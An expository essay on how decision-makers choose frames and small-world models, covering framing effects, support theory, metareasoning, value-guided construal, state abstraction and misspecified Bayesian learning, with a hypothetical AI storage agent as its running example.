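
| List | Program | If the backups are old | If they are recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | If old then delete else move | Delete | Move |
| First | If old then move else delete | Move | Delete |
| Second | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| Second | Move | Move | Move |

Whether the backups are old or recent, each list contains one deletion and one move. Suppose the agent would rather delete the backups only if they are old than delete them whatever their age. The axiom then requires it to like moving them whatever their age at least as much as deleting them only if they are recent. Both comparisons depend on whether it is better to move or delete recent backups, so the agent should judge both the same way.

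The axiom is stronger than it looks. It implies, among other things, that preferences are transitive and that an agent is indifferent between two programs that always lead to the same primitive choice.

If the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, the theorem guarantees states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which the agent always prefers the program with the higher expected utility. In the simplest case, a state is a full set of answers to the tests, so ten basic tests give up to 1,024 states. An outcome can be a state paired with a primitive choice, such as "recent backups, deleted". For agents that cannot compare every pair of programs, Blume and colleagues use a set of probability or utility functions instead of a single one.

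With outcomes like these, as in Jeffrey's theory, an agent's preferences do not determine its probabilities. An agent that gives recent backups twice as much weight as old ones when it chooses may think the backups are twice as likely to be recent as old, or it may care twice as much about recent ones.

### The lung cancer experiment

Blume and colleagues apply the theory to an experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982), in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and another read how many would be dead.

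| Stage | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Only 18% preferred radiation when they read the survival figures, but 44% did when they read the mortality figures.

In the theory, "90 live" and "10 die" are separate tests, and no axiom connects them. Let L be the whole survival description and D the whole mortality description. The first group compares the programs "if L then surgery else a" and "if L then radiation else a", where a is any choice. Both programs do the same thing when L is false, so the comparison depends only on the states in which L is true. The second group makes the same comparison with D in place of L.

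An agent that does not link L with D allows for four states, two of which are impossible. Here is one such agent, with invented numbers:

| State | Probability | Utility of surgery minus utility of radiation |
|---|---|---|
| L and D are both true | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only L is true | 1/4 | +1 |
| Only D is true | 1/4 | −1 |
| Neither is true | 1/4 | 0 |

Surgery's expected utility is higher than radiation's by 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 when the agent considers L, and lower by the same amount when it considers D. The agent therefore chooses surgery when it reads the survival figures and radiation when it reads the mortality figures. Yet it maximises expected utility with the same probabilities and utilities in both cases, and any agent that does so satisfies the cancellation axiom.

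To represent someone who sees the connection, Blume and colleagues add a background theory, a set of statements the agent treats as true in every state. If the theory includes "k live if and only if 100 − k die", the two middle states disappear. L and D are then either both true or both false, so the agent has to make the same choice whichever it reads. Blume and colleagues also represent agents that get the logic itself wrong by including states in which a statement and its negation are both true, or neither is.

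They think this explains the framing effect "for the right reason", which is that people do not necessarily treat the two descriptions as equivalent. This is probably not the full explanation. McNeil's subjects included physicians, who could work out that 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths, although they may not have done so. The theory would also fit people who moved towards radiation after reading the survival figures. Explaining why they moved away from it takes a psychological assumption, for example that cutting deaths from 10 to 0 makes a stronger impression than raising survivors from 90 to 100.

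### Acts described only by their results

"Cut the storage bill" specifies a result but not a method. Bjorndahl and Halpern extend the theory to acts of this kind, writing do(φ) for the act of making a statement φ true. A policymaker considering raising the minimum wage to $15 compares do(the minimum wage is $15) with do(true), which amounts to doing nothing. The first act leaves many things unsettled, such as whether businesses will close or replace workers with machines.

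Bjorndahl and Halpern fill the gap with an idea from the philosophy of "what if" statements. The act takes the agent from the actual state to the closest state in which φ is true. Agents may disagree about which state is closest, and in their theorem, each agent's idea of closeness comes from its preferences.

The storage agent's bill is lower both in states where the backups are gone and in states where they are on cheaper storage. If the agent regards cheaper storage as the closer state, do(the bill is lower) is worth $5,000, so the agent prefers it to doing nothing. If it regards deletion as closer, the same act is worth −$12,000, and it prefers to do nothing. An agent with either view can satisfy every axiom, because no axiom requires losing the data to count as a bigger change than moving it.

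In this version of the theory, framing can affect acts as well as tests. An agent might support a rule that every citizen must receive at least $15 an hour and oppose a rule that every business owner must pay at least that much, even if an observer can see that the rules are equivalent.

### How the list of possibilities changes their probabilities

An agent that constructs its own states also has to judge how likely they are, and its judgements may depend on how it divides them up. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this using a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree covered reasons a car might not start. People estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch, including one for "all other problems". Some saw the full tree, and others saw a version with three branches missing.

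| Missing branches | Share "all other problems" should have received | Share people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

The middle column is the sum of the shares that people with the full tree gave to the missing branches and to "all other problems". People who saw a shortened tree moved most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. Car mechanics also underestimated what was missing. Splitting a branch in two made people think it mattered more.

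Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in 1994, called support theory. They suggested that people attach probabilities to descriptions instead of events. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which reflects the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

People tend to judge an event more likely when its description spells out what it includes. In one experiment, people estimated a 58% chance that a randomly selected death in the United States was due to natural causes. When people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%.

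Adding detail to a frame does not always make it more accurate. The longer list brought the estimate for natural causes of death closer to the true figure of about 92%. But when people judged accidents, murders and other unnatural causes separately, their estimate for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53%, further from the true figure of about 8%.

The economists David Ahn and Haluk Ergin built a theory of choice on this idea, which they published in 2010 as *Framing Contingencies*. In their theory, a description is a partition of the states. Every event E has a weight, ν(E), and the agent turns the weights of the cells in front of it into probabilities by dividing each by their total. The value of an act f on a partition is then:

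V(f) = sum over cells E of [ν(E) ÷ total weight of all the cells] × u(outcome of f in E)

If the weight of every event equals the sum of the weights of its parts, the partition doesn't affect the agent's choices, and the model is ordinary expected utility. Otherwise, splitting a cell of the partition may change what the agent chooses.

If the storage agent gives "data not needed" a weight of 998 and "data needed" a weight of 2, the probability of needing the data is 2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2%. Deleting the backups is then worth $6,000 and moving them is worth $5,000, so the agent deletes them. If the agent instead splits "data needed" into "needed for a lawsuit", "needed for an audit" and "needed after an outage", with weights of 1.5, 1.5 and 1, the total weight is 1,002 and the probability of needing the data is 4 ÷ 1,002, or about 0.4%. Deleting is now worth about $4,000, so the agent moves the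 backups, although it has learned nothing new about the company.

These results show a limit to the constructive view. How often each fault keeps a car from starting does not depend on which tree a person sees. People who saw different trees gave estimates that could not all be right, so it would be a mistake to treat their probabilities as equally good constructions.

### Whether the view can criticise a bad frame

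The main objection to the constructive view is that it seems to count almost any framing effect as rational, because it takes an agent's states and outcomes to be whatever makes sense of its choices. The axioms do rule out some combinations of preferences. The storage agent breaks the cancellation axiom if it prefers deleting only old backups to deleting regardless of age, and also prefers deleting only recent ones to moving regardless of age. But an agent that considers only the size of the bill can satisfy every axiom and still delete data that the company may need.

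Blume and colleagues can reply that the agent's background theory is open to criticism. Someone who rejects "90 live if and only if 10 die", for example, has made a mistake in arithmetic. This reply works well when the missing statement is a matter of logic or mathematics, but less well for a statement such as "nobody needs backups that are seven years old", because the axioms do not help the agent decide whether to believe it.

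A second reply is to ask for evidence. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* argues that a theory of rational belief should distinguish well-founded judgements from arbitrary ones. Consistency cannot distinguish them, since an agent that guesses 2% may be as consistent as one that has checked the records. Shafer does better by asking how closely the agent's evidence resembles a gambler's knowledge of the odds, and whether the frame can express what that evidence suggests. An agent that had seen a letter threatening a lawsuit, but had no state in which the company needed its files, would fail the second test.

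Kim judges a frame by the goal the decision-maker has adopted for the problem. If the storage agent's goal is to save the company money, its frame is defective because it leaves out a possible loss of a million dollars. If its goal is only to minimize the next bill, the same frame includes everything relevant, and a critic has to object to the goal instead.

That reply is less satisfying for an AI agent than for Carl, who can choose for himself how much he cares about Everest. The storage agent acts for a company, and it can be wrong about what the company wants. The agent may have to construct a goal from a vague instruction, but that does not make it the company's goal.

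## The view that the best frame is the one that repays its cost

On a third view, choosing a frame is itself a decision. Adding a detail takes time, memory or somebody's attention, but it may lead to a better act. An agent should therefore add details only as long as the expected improvement is worth more than the effort. Laskey and Lehner (1994), in *Metareasoning and the problem of small worlds*, describe building and revising small worlds as a "meta-level decision problem", which makes it a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason.

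On this view, the storage agent should use the fuller frame unless doing so costs more than $17,000, because considering whether the company will need the data changes its choice from an act worth −$12,000 to one worth $5,000. If the chance of needing the data were 0.2% instead of 2%, both frames would lead the agent to delete the backups, so the simpler frame would be better because the extra thought wouldn't change the choice.

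A frame can therefore be bad even if the agent's preferences within it are consistent, a criticism that is hard to make on the constructive view. A frame that doesn't match the grand world can still be good if removing the mismatch would improve the agent's decisions too little to justify the effort.

### What one more detail is worth

Much of the theory dates from the early 1990s, though several of the papers went online only in 2013. Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, worked out how to value an improvement to a frame before making it:

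net value of refining = expected value of the best act after refining − expected value of the best act now − cost of refining

Refining a model can mean improving a probability or a utility, splitting a state, adding an option, or adding a factor that affects a probability, such as wind speed in a weather forecast. The cost of refining includes any extra computing that the larger model needs.

In their example, a host is choosing between an indoor and an outdoor party. An outdoor party is worth 0 in rain and 1 in sunshine, and an indoor one is worth 0.67 in rain and 0.57 in sunshine. With a 40% chance of rain, indoors is slightly better, at 0.61 against 0.60. The host thinks further research could put the chance of rain anywhere from 30% to 50%, and outdoors is better below about 39%. On average the research would add about 0.02 to the value of the party, so it is worth doing only if it costs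 less than that.

The storage agent can do the same calculation. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the backups are dead and a 20% chance that they belong to a live project, in which case the company has a 1% chance of needing them. The overall chance of needing them is 0.2%, so the agent would delete them, for an expected gain of $6,000. If it first found out whether they belonged to a live project, it would delete dead backups and gain $8,000, or move live ones and gain $5,000. That averages $7,400, so finding out is worth up to $1,400.

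This calculation needs a forecast of what the refinement will reveal. Poh and Horvitz suspected that expert analysts have such expectations, and suggested that automated systems could collect statistics from earlier refinements. To keep the work manageable, they proposed making the single refinement with the highest net value, recalculating, and stopping when none has a positive net value. A system that does this may stop too soon if two refinements help only in combination, so they also considered looking two steps ahead.

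### When leaving things out costs nothing

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, asked when an agent that considers only some facts and options will choose among them as a fully aware agent would. They found two conditions that are jointly sufficient. The facts it considers must be statistically independent of the facts it leaves out. And utility must split into a part u₁, which depends only on what the agent considers, and a part u₂, which depends only on the rest:

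u = u₁ + u₂ + k × u₁ × u₂

Here k is a constant, and 1 + k × u₁ and 1 + k × u₂ are always positive. If k is 0, the two parts simply add up, and the agent can maximise the first without knowing about the second. For any other k, the formula is equivalent to:

1 + k × u = (1 + k × u₁) × (1 + k × u₂)

The omitted part then multiplies the considered part by a positive number. That changes how much is at stake but not which act is best.

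The storage agent can ignore a rise in the company's office rent, because it costs the same whatever the agent does. Whether the company will need its data, however, makes a difference only if the agent deletes the backups. The loss depends on both an act the agent considers and a fact it leaves out, so utility doesn't split in the required way.

Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent". An agent can get a single choice right without meeting them, as the storage agent does at a 0.2% chance. When the conditions hold, telling the agent about further possibilities only gives it more work.

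An agent might also reach good forecasts by trying one small world after another. Laskey (2013), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, analyses an agent that forecasts a series of events but can hold only two models at once. After each event, the agent compares its current model with a rival and keeps the better one, judged by its initial plausibility and its fit to everything observed so far. Laskey proved that if one of the models is correct and the search keeps returning to all of them, the agent's forecasts converge on those of the correct model. The agent never has to write down a larger model combining them, and the proof does not assume that it has any beliefs about a grand world.

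This result holds in the long run, for an agent that remembers all its data. An agent that compares models only on recent events can drop a correct model for a wrong one, however long it has been searching. Both versions also depend on feedback, but the storage agent deletes the backups only once and may not find out that they mattered until they are gone.

A small world that is good enough at the start may become worse as the agent learns. *Conflict and Surprise* (2013), also by Laskey, explains that using a small world amounts to taking its assumptions as true. The error is tiny while those assumptions are very probable, but evidence can magnify it. Suppose the chance that the company will need its data is 0.2%. A lawyer's letter then arrives that is 1,000 times as likely if the company will need the data as if it won't. The chance rises to about 67%, but an agent with no state in which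 anyone needs the data cannot make that update.

### Value-guided construal

In psychology, the idea that a frame should repay its cost has become a testable theory of how people plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call a simplified version of a task a construal. Their theory, value-guided construal, scores a construal c as follows:

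VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

VOR stands for "value of representation". π_c is the best plan for the simplified task, and U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real task. C(c) is the cost of keeping the construal in mind, which Ho and colleagues set equal to the number of causes and effects it includes.

A plan made using the simplified task has to be scored by how it turns out in the real one. Someone who plans to pull a coffee table across a room, but leaves the couch out of the construal, expects no trouble and then falls over the couch.

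Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes, in which each step lowers the score by 1, and so does each obstacle kept in mind. Suppose a maze has seven obstacles, and the shortest route takes 12 steps and goes around one of them. A person who keeps only that obstacle in mind scores −12 − 1 = −13. A person who keeps all seven in mind scores −12 − 7 = −19. A person who ignores all seven plans a route through an obstacle and gets stuck, which is worse than either.

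In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle, and they generally reported more awareness of those the theory predicted they would keep in mind. In the second experiment, with 162 people, the obstacles vanished after the first move, so people had to plan the whole route in advance. The third experiment used four mazes in which an important obstacle lay far from the best route. Half of its 156 participants had to say which of two places an obstacle had occupied. In the last two experiments, 167 and 179 people could see an obstacle only while they held the mouse over it, which showed which obstacles they looked at while planning. The theory's predictions matched people's behaviour in all five experiments.

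People might remember an obstacle just because they had seen it or steered past it. Ho and colleagues therefore had one group look at the same patterns while waiting for a red dot, and another follow "breadcrumbs" along someone else's route. Value-guided construal still helped predict what planners remembered after the analysis accounted for these groups' answers. They also compared it with ten other predictors, including distance from the goal and how often a standard search program ran into each obstacle. Across nine measures, removing value-guided construal always worsened the fit the most or second most. In the first experiment, however, an obstacle's distance from the path a person took mattered more.

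Ho and colleagues left open how people find a good construal. To get their predictions, they had a computer make a plan for every possible subset of the obstacles and test each plan in the full maze.

### Building the frame while planning

People may never compare whole frames. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that people build a frame while they imagine carrying out a plan. Their model of a person in a maze starts with little more than the goal and the walls that every maze shares. It plans a route and follows it in simulation, checking the real maze before each step. If an obstacle blocks the next square, the model adds it to the frame and plans again. It gradually drops obstacles that it hasn't needed for a while.

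Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data. When people had to recall where obstacles had been, the new model and value-guided construal did about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. The new model was better at predicting which obstacles people uncovered with a computer mouse, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in the two experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal.

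They then designed a task on which the theories make different predictions. People saw a ball above an array of obstacles and predicted which of five buckets it would fall into. Some obstacles lay in the ball's path but made no difference to which bucket it reached. Others had a large effect on the bucket, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. People remembered the obstacles in the ball's path better, whereas value-guided construal predicts better memory for the ones that affect the result. The new model's predictions correlated with people's memories at 0.84, and those of value-guided construal at −0.65.

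This is strong evidence against value-guided construal as an account of what people do in such tasks, though not as a standard for what they should do. People seem to keep whatever their imagined path runs into, which is often but not always what matters. In simulations on 40 random mazes, this shortcut gave the best balance of route length, computing and memory under most assumptions about how to weight them.

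It works partly because these tasks are simple. An obstacle matters only when the moving object is close to it, and the whole scene stays in view. The storage agent's problem has neither feature. If the agent imagines deleting the backups, the first effect is a lower bill. A lawsuit might come months later, and the file system may contain no sign of it.

### How machines learn what to ignore

Software agents can learn frames too. One method in reinforcement learning is state abstraction, which merges states that the agent does not need to tell apart. Unlike Savage's states, these change as the agent acts. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. A cautious rule merges two states only if every action has the same Q in both, so the agent can still expect as much reward as before.

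A looser rule merges two states whenever they have the same best action. The merged states then contain enough information to act on, but perhaps not to plan with. Suppose the storage agent can move data with a reliable tool or a faulty one, both of which erase the original. Once the original is gone, the agent's best action is to close the ticket, whether the copy is sound or corrupt. If the agent merges "sound copy" with "corrupt copy", it will still close the ticket when it should, but it can no longer work out which tool to use.

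Merges can also be approximate. Suppose that, for each action, Q differs by at most $300 between the merged states. An agent that picks the action with the best average then loses at most $600 on that choice, because the rejected action can be worth at most $300 more than its average, and the chosen action at most $300 less than its own. These losses can add up over many choices.

Value equivalence applies the same idea to a world model, which is an agent's learned model of how its environment responds to actions. Christopher Grimm and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. For a given set of plans and a given set of ways to value the next state, two models are value equivalent if they always agree on this quantity:

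expected immediate reward + discount × expected value of the next state

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A world model can be value equivalent to the real environment if it gives the same results when used to value a given set of plans, even if it is wrong about everything else. The more plans and valuations it has to work for, the fewer details it can leave out. DeepMind's MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, plans with a similar model. DeepMind trained the model to predict rewards, promising moves and eventual results, but not what the board or screen would look like.

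Both methods tie a frame to a goal. Suppose the storage agent now handles backups one set at a time. Half the sets hold European customers' records, and half hold American customers'. Moving any set to cheaper storage in the United States saves $500. The company then introduces a $10,000 internal charge for moving European records out of Europe.

| Backup set | Act | Value under the first goal | Value after the charge |
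|---|---|---|---|
| European | Move | $500 | −$9,500 |
| European | Keep | $0 | $0 |
| American | Move | $500 | $500 |
| American | Keep | $0 | $0 |

Under the first goal, the agent can merge European and American sets without loss, because each act has the same value for both. After the charge, an agent that can tell them apart moves only the American sets and gains $250 per set on average. An agent with the merged state has to treat all sets alike. Moving a set is now worth −$4,500 on average, so its best option is to keep them all and gain nothing. If nobody updates the agent's values, it will go on moving every set and lose an average of $4,500 per set.

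If an agent has stopped recording a distinction, changing its reward does not restore it. For example, a world model trained only to predict savings need not represent where customers live. Developers who expect an agent's goals to change should therefore count a detail's value for later goals as well as for the current one.

### Whether choosing a frame requires the full model

Scoring a simplified maze with the value-guided construal formula requires knowing how the resulting plan would do in the real maze, and working that out takes the full model that the simplification was supposed to avoid. Chen and colleagues point out that finding the best frame this way takes more computation than planning with every object included. The number of possible subsets grows from 128 with seven obstacles to more than a million with 20. An agent could save effort by comparing only some of them, but choosing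 which to compare is another decision that takes computation, and so on without end.

Formal work confirms that the problem is serious. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) notes that deciding how to reason is always at least as hard as the underlying problem, and often harder. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) derived hardness results for three settings they expected most real metareasoning systems to encounter.

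Defenders can reply that the formula is a standard for judging frames, and that an agent need not calculate it. Ho and colleagues use it this way, and warn against reading their calculation as a description of how people think. A developer with a good simulator could score many frames in advance and give the agent the ones that score well. But an agent with an unfamiliar task would still need some way to choose a frame.

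The agent can sometimes put a limit on the value of further thought without working out that value. If there is a 2% chance that the company will need the data, a storage agent that knew for certain whether it would be needed would gain 0.98 × $8,000 + 0.02 × $5,000 = $7,940 on average. Moving the backups without knowing gains $5,000, so investigating the question can't be worth more than $2,940. The agent can calculate this limit without considering any particular lawsuit that might require the data.

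*Learning to select computations*, by Callaway, Gul and colleagues, combines limits like this with experience. Their example is an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado and has time for only a few computer simulations. If more thought generally improves decisions, further simulations are worth at least as much as running one more and then deciding, and at most as much as learning the whole truth. Their program estimates the value of a simulation as a weighted average of such limits minus a penalty for running it, and learns the weights through practice. On a test with two to five options of unknown quality, it scored 0.654, or 99.1% of the best possible score. A rule that considered only the next step scored 0.60, and thinking for as long as possible scored 0.20.

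Godara and Alemán proved a related result, that the best policy for a class of gambling problems never includes thinking that leaves the next act unchanged. For the same reason, the storage agent needs to know only whether the chance of needing the data is above or below 0.3%.

Another way to limit the regress is to do the computation for metareasoning once, during training, and reuse the result on many tasks. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) train a controller that decides when a robot should plan and when it should act. The controller works from a short summary of the problem and of the planner's progress, such as the size of its search tree. A robot crossing a radioactive site, for example, could stop to plan where the radiation is low. Once trained, the controller takes little computation to use, and it did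 better than several other methods on two families of problems. Budd and colleagues note that the program for the tornado problem needs far more computation and has not scaled beyond small tasks.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, take a similar shortcut with value-guided construal in driving. They train one driving policy and hide objects from it, rather than making a new plan for every subset of objects. They also allow for habits of attention. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice by default, while someone from southern California may ignore it. On their simulated road, a driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses one icy patch, and a driver with a strong tendency crosses two and risks hitting parked cars.

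The southern Californian's habit sensibly saves effort at home but is dangerous in North Dakota. An AI agent's learned shortcuts can have the same problem, and rare losses make it worse. If an agent practises on 50 deletion tasks, each with a 2% chance that someone needs the data, there is a 36% chance that it never sees a loss. If the chance per task is 0.4%, which is still high enough to make deletion the wrong choice in the original example, that rises to 82%. An agent that never sees a loss could easily learn that asking about the data is a waste of effort.

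The limits on the value of thinking have a related weakness, because the agent calculates them with its own probabilities. If its frame has no state in which anyone needs the data, the agent will calculate that perfect information about whether anyone needs it is worth $0 instead of $2,940, and will not investigate. Budd and colleagues assume that the planner has an accurate model of its environment and describe metareasoning without one as "largely an open problem".

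*Bayesian Meta-Reasoning* (Laskey, 2013) offers a partial remedy, a way to test whether a model is adequate without specifying an alternative. If the model fails, the separate parts of the test can guide the search for a better one. But to detect a failure, the agent needs evidence that conflicts with its model, and the storage agent may receive none before it deletes the backups.

Grant and Quiggin suggest a different response. In their framework, an agent can never be certain that it has overlooked something, but it can infer from past experience that its frame is probably incomplete. They think this could justify supplementing expected utility with a rule of thumb, such as the precautionary principle, or replacing it with a theory that allows several sets of probabilities.

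## The view that an agent should assume its model is wrong

A fourth view holds that an agent should assume that its frame is normally incomplete and that none of its models is correct, and should choose acts that would turn out tolerably even if the truth differed from all of them. The view has roots in statistics and in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, and economists have done much of the work of turning it into decision rules. Their rules deal much better with wrong probabilities than with missing outcomes.

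### What learning does when every candidate is wrong

Suppose an agent wants to know how often a coin lands heads. It considers only two candidates, 20% and 70%, and thinks them equally likely. The coin is in fact fair, and 100 tosses produce 50 heads. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of 70% are then:

(0.7⁵⁰ × 0.3⁵⁰) ÷ (0.2⁵⁰ × 0.8⁵⁰) = (0.21 ÷ 0.16)⁵⁰ ≈ 800,000 to 1

The agent is practically certain of something false, and more tosses will only make it more certain. It values a bet that pays $1 on heads at $0.70, so it will pay $0.60 for a bet worth $0.50.

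A coin that landed heads 70% of the time would give 50 or fewer heads in 100 tosses about once in 45,000 attempts. This improbability does not count against the 70% candidate, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, and the 20% candidate fits the tosses even worse.

The winner is the candidate closest to the truth by a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true process q and a model p, it is:

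KL(q, p) = sum over results of q(result) × log[q(result) ÷ p(result)]

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as p gives lower probabilities to things that happen often. With natural logarithms, the 70% candidate is 0.087 from a fair coin and the 20% candidate is 0.223 from it. On average, each toss adds the difference, 0.136, to the logarithm of the odds in favor of the 70% candidate.

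Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions an agent's beliefs eventually concentrate on the candidates closest to the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this to much larger families of models. If several candidates are equally close, the agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only a 30% or 70% chance of heads. When heads lead by ten tosses, the odds are about 4,800 to 1 for 70%, and when tails lead by ten, the odds are the same for 30%. A fair coin will produce both leads repeatedly, so the agent will keep switching between near-certainty in 70% and near-certainty in 30%.

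An agent sometimes makes better decisions with a model that is further from the truth. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) describes a bettor who wins 1 for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gets 0 for not betting. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the bettor considers only two models, in which the chance of heads is 90% or 40%. The 40% model is closer to the truth, so the bettor learns to bet on tails and loses 0.2 per toss on average. Believing the 90% model would have led the bettor to bet on heads, which is the right bet.

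Learning more slowly can help. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study an agent that moves only part of the way from its old belief to the one Bayes' rule gives, and takes smaller steps as observations accumulate. They prove that its predictions converge on those of the best mixture of its models. In the first coin example, the agent would end up with weights of 0.4 on 20% and 0.6 on 70%, which together predict a 50% chance of heads, so it would refuse to pay $0.60 for the bet. But no mixture of 20% and 70% predicts a 90% chance of heads, so slow learning corrects the agent's predictions only when the true probability lies between those its models predict.

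### When the agent's acts keep the error alive

The agent's beliefs did not affect the coin tosses, but in many problems they affect what the agent does and therefore what it sees. Suppose a taxpayer can earn $40,000 and pay 25% of it in tax, or earn $80,000 and pay 50%. The extra work for the higher income is as bad as losing $16,000, so the lower income is worth $30,000 and the higher one $24,000. But the taxpayer wrongly assumes that everyone pays one flat rate. Someone who earns $80,000 sees a rate of 50%, concludes that the lower income would be worth only $20,000, and goes on working too much. Because they keep earning $80,000, every tax bill shows a 50% rate, and they never see the 25% rate that would correct the error.

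Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, analyse situations like this one. An agent is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- Its acts are the best ones according to its beliefs.
- Its beliefs give positive probability only to the models closest to the truth, where closeness counts each act in proportion to how often the agent takes it.

Esponda and Pouzo proved that if a learning agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. The second condition gives no weight to acts the agent never takes, so the agent's beliefs about those acts can be badly wrong.

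One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticises students. In the example, feedback has no effect and each performance is independent of the last. A student who has just done badly will therefore probably do better next time, and one who has just done well will probably do worse. The instructor overlooks this and concludes that criticism improves performance and praise worsens it. If the instructor criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest, the criticised students will improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and the praised students will decline by as much.

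The instructor then starts criticising good performances too, limited only by the harm that saying something untrue does to their reputation. If that harm is about 1.8 times the size of the untruth, in the example's units, the instructor ends up criticising 84% of performances. The few they still praise are so good that the next performance is worse by 1.5 standard deviations on average, which makes praise look even more harmful than before.

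Learning can also fail to settle on one act. Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller who can charge 2 or 10. The seller sells 34 units at the low price, for revenue of 68, and 2 units at the high price, for revenue of 20. However, the seller considers only demand curves that are too flat. After selling at the low price, the seller expects the high price to bring in 100, but after trying the high price, the low one looks better. In equilibrium, the seller charges the high price one time in 36.

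A wrong model can still lead to the right act. Esponda and Pouzo consider the case where the taxpayer assumes a fixed charge plus a constant rate on each extra dollar. They show that, under their assumptions, the taxpayer learns the correct average rate on an extra dollar at the income the taxpayer actually earns. That rate is all the taxpayer needs to work the right amount, even with wrong beliefs about the tax on other incomes.

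The same analysis applies to learning programs. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) uses Berk–Nash equilibrium in Markov decision processes, which are closely related to the model developers commonly use for an AI agent's task. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-making Under Model Misspecification*, study Thompson sampling, a popular method in which a program randomly draws a model according to its current beliefs and takes the best act under that model. With two options and a misspecified set of models, the program may settle on the correct model, settle on an incorrect one, or never settle.

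### Hedging against a wrong model

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. According to the economists Hansen and Sargent, Savage's axioms undermined this distinction because they do not allow for a person's fear that their own probabilities are wrong.

An agent can allow for error in its model by using the max-min rule. It keeps a set of models, finds each act's lowest expected utility under any of them, and chooses the act for which that value is highest. Vanessa Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates this with balls drawn from an urn. If the chance of red could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet that pays $100 on red is worth $30, and so is a bet that pays $100 on the other colour. No single probability can give both answers, because one of the bets is certain to pay, so their values would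 have to add up to $100. Under max-min, the storage agent moves the backups if the chance of needing them is above 0.3% in any of its models.

The max-min rule takes every model in the set equally seriously and ignores those just outside it. Hansen and Sargent's rule is more gradual. The agent starts with one model p and considers every alternative q, but adds a penalty that grows with the distance between them:

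score of an act = minimum over q of [expected utility under q + θ × KL(q, p)]

You can picture an opponent who picks q to make the act look as bad as possible, but who incurs a penalty of θ (theta) for each unit of distance between q and p. When θ is small, the opponent can pick a q far from p with little penalty, so the agent is more cautious.

The agent does not have to search through the alternatives. Let Z be the average of exp(−u ÷ θ) under p. Define q* as the model that multiplies the probability of each state by exp(−u ÷ θ) and divides by Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity in brackets then equals:

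θ × KL(q, q*) − θ × log Z

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q is q*. The minimum is therefore −θ × log Z, or:

score of an act = −θ × log E_p[exp(−u ÷ θ)]

Suppose the storage agent believes there is a 0.1% chance that the backups will be needed, and measures utility in thousands of dollars. Moving the backups yields 5. Deleting them yields 8 if they aren't needed and −992 if they are.

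| θ | Score for deleting | Score for moving | Chance of needing the data under q* for deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no hedging) | 7 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 5 | 0.27% |
| 200 | −19.5 | 5 | 12.9% |

The agent deletes the backups when θ is 1,000 and moves them when θ is 200. The choice changes when θ is about 524. Moving them scores 5 at every θ because the result doesn't depend on the probabilities.

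### Doubting one model and doubting them all

An agent with several models can doubt which of them is right, and whether any of them is. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci separate these two doubts. They call a model "structured" if the agent has a substantive reason for using it, such as a scientific theory. All other models are "unstructured" and serve only to protect the agent in case the structured ones are wrong. The agent penalises each unstructured model by its distance from the nearest structured one. If the penalty is θ times the KL divergence, the agent can calculate Hansen and Sargent's score under each structured model and use the lowest score.

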